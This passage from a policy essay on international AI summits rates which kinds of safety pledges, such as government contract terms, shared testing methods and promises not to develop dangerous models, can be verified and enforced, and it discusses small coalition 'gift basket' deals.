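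| Safety conditions in governments' own AI contracts | Fairly high | Published contract terms | Good |
| Common methods for testing models | Moderate, but access to many models would depend on their developers | Published methods and results | Good |
| Safety frameworks from developers | Low, unless the companies sign too | Publication, and partly quality | Better as a company pledge |
| Protection of models against theft | Low, since most advanced models are elsewhere | Only what inspectors report | Partial |
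| Common limits on acceptable risk | Low to moderate | The text, but not how governments would apply it | Partial |
| Promises not to develop or release dangerous models | Very low | Little without inspections | Poor |

The pledges that suit AI summits well are fairly modest. They improve how governments buy, test and respond to AI, and have less effect on what the leading companies build. Leicht would probably count some of them among the narrow deals that summits are useful for.

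For the partial cases, a gift basket could be a first step. For instance, a group of states might agree on a security level for its own developers and hope that American companies would adopt it to win customers. The companies might do so, but the group would have little power to require it.

The value of a promise not to build something depends almost entirely on the states most likely to refuse. Signatures from forty countries without leading AI developers would not make the promise much stronger, and could give the false impression that the danger had been dealt with. The United States and China would have to negotiate that kind of limit themselves, with a way to check each other's compliance.
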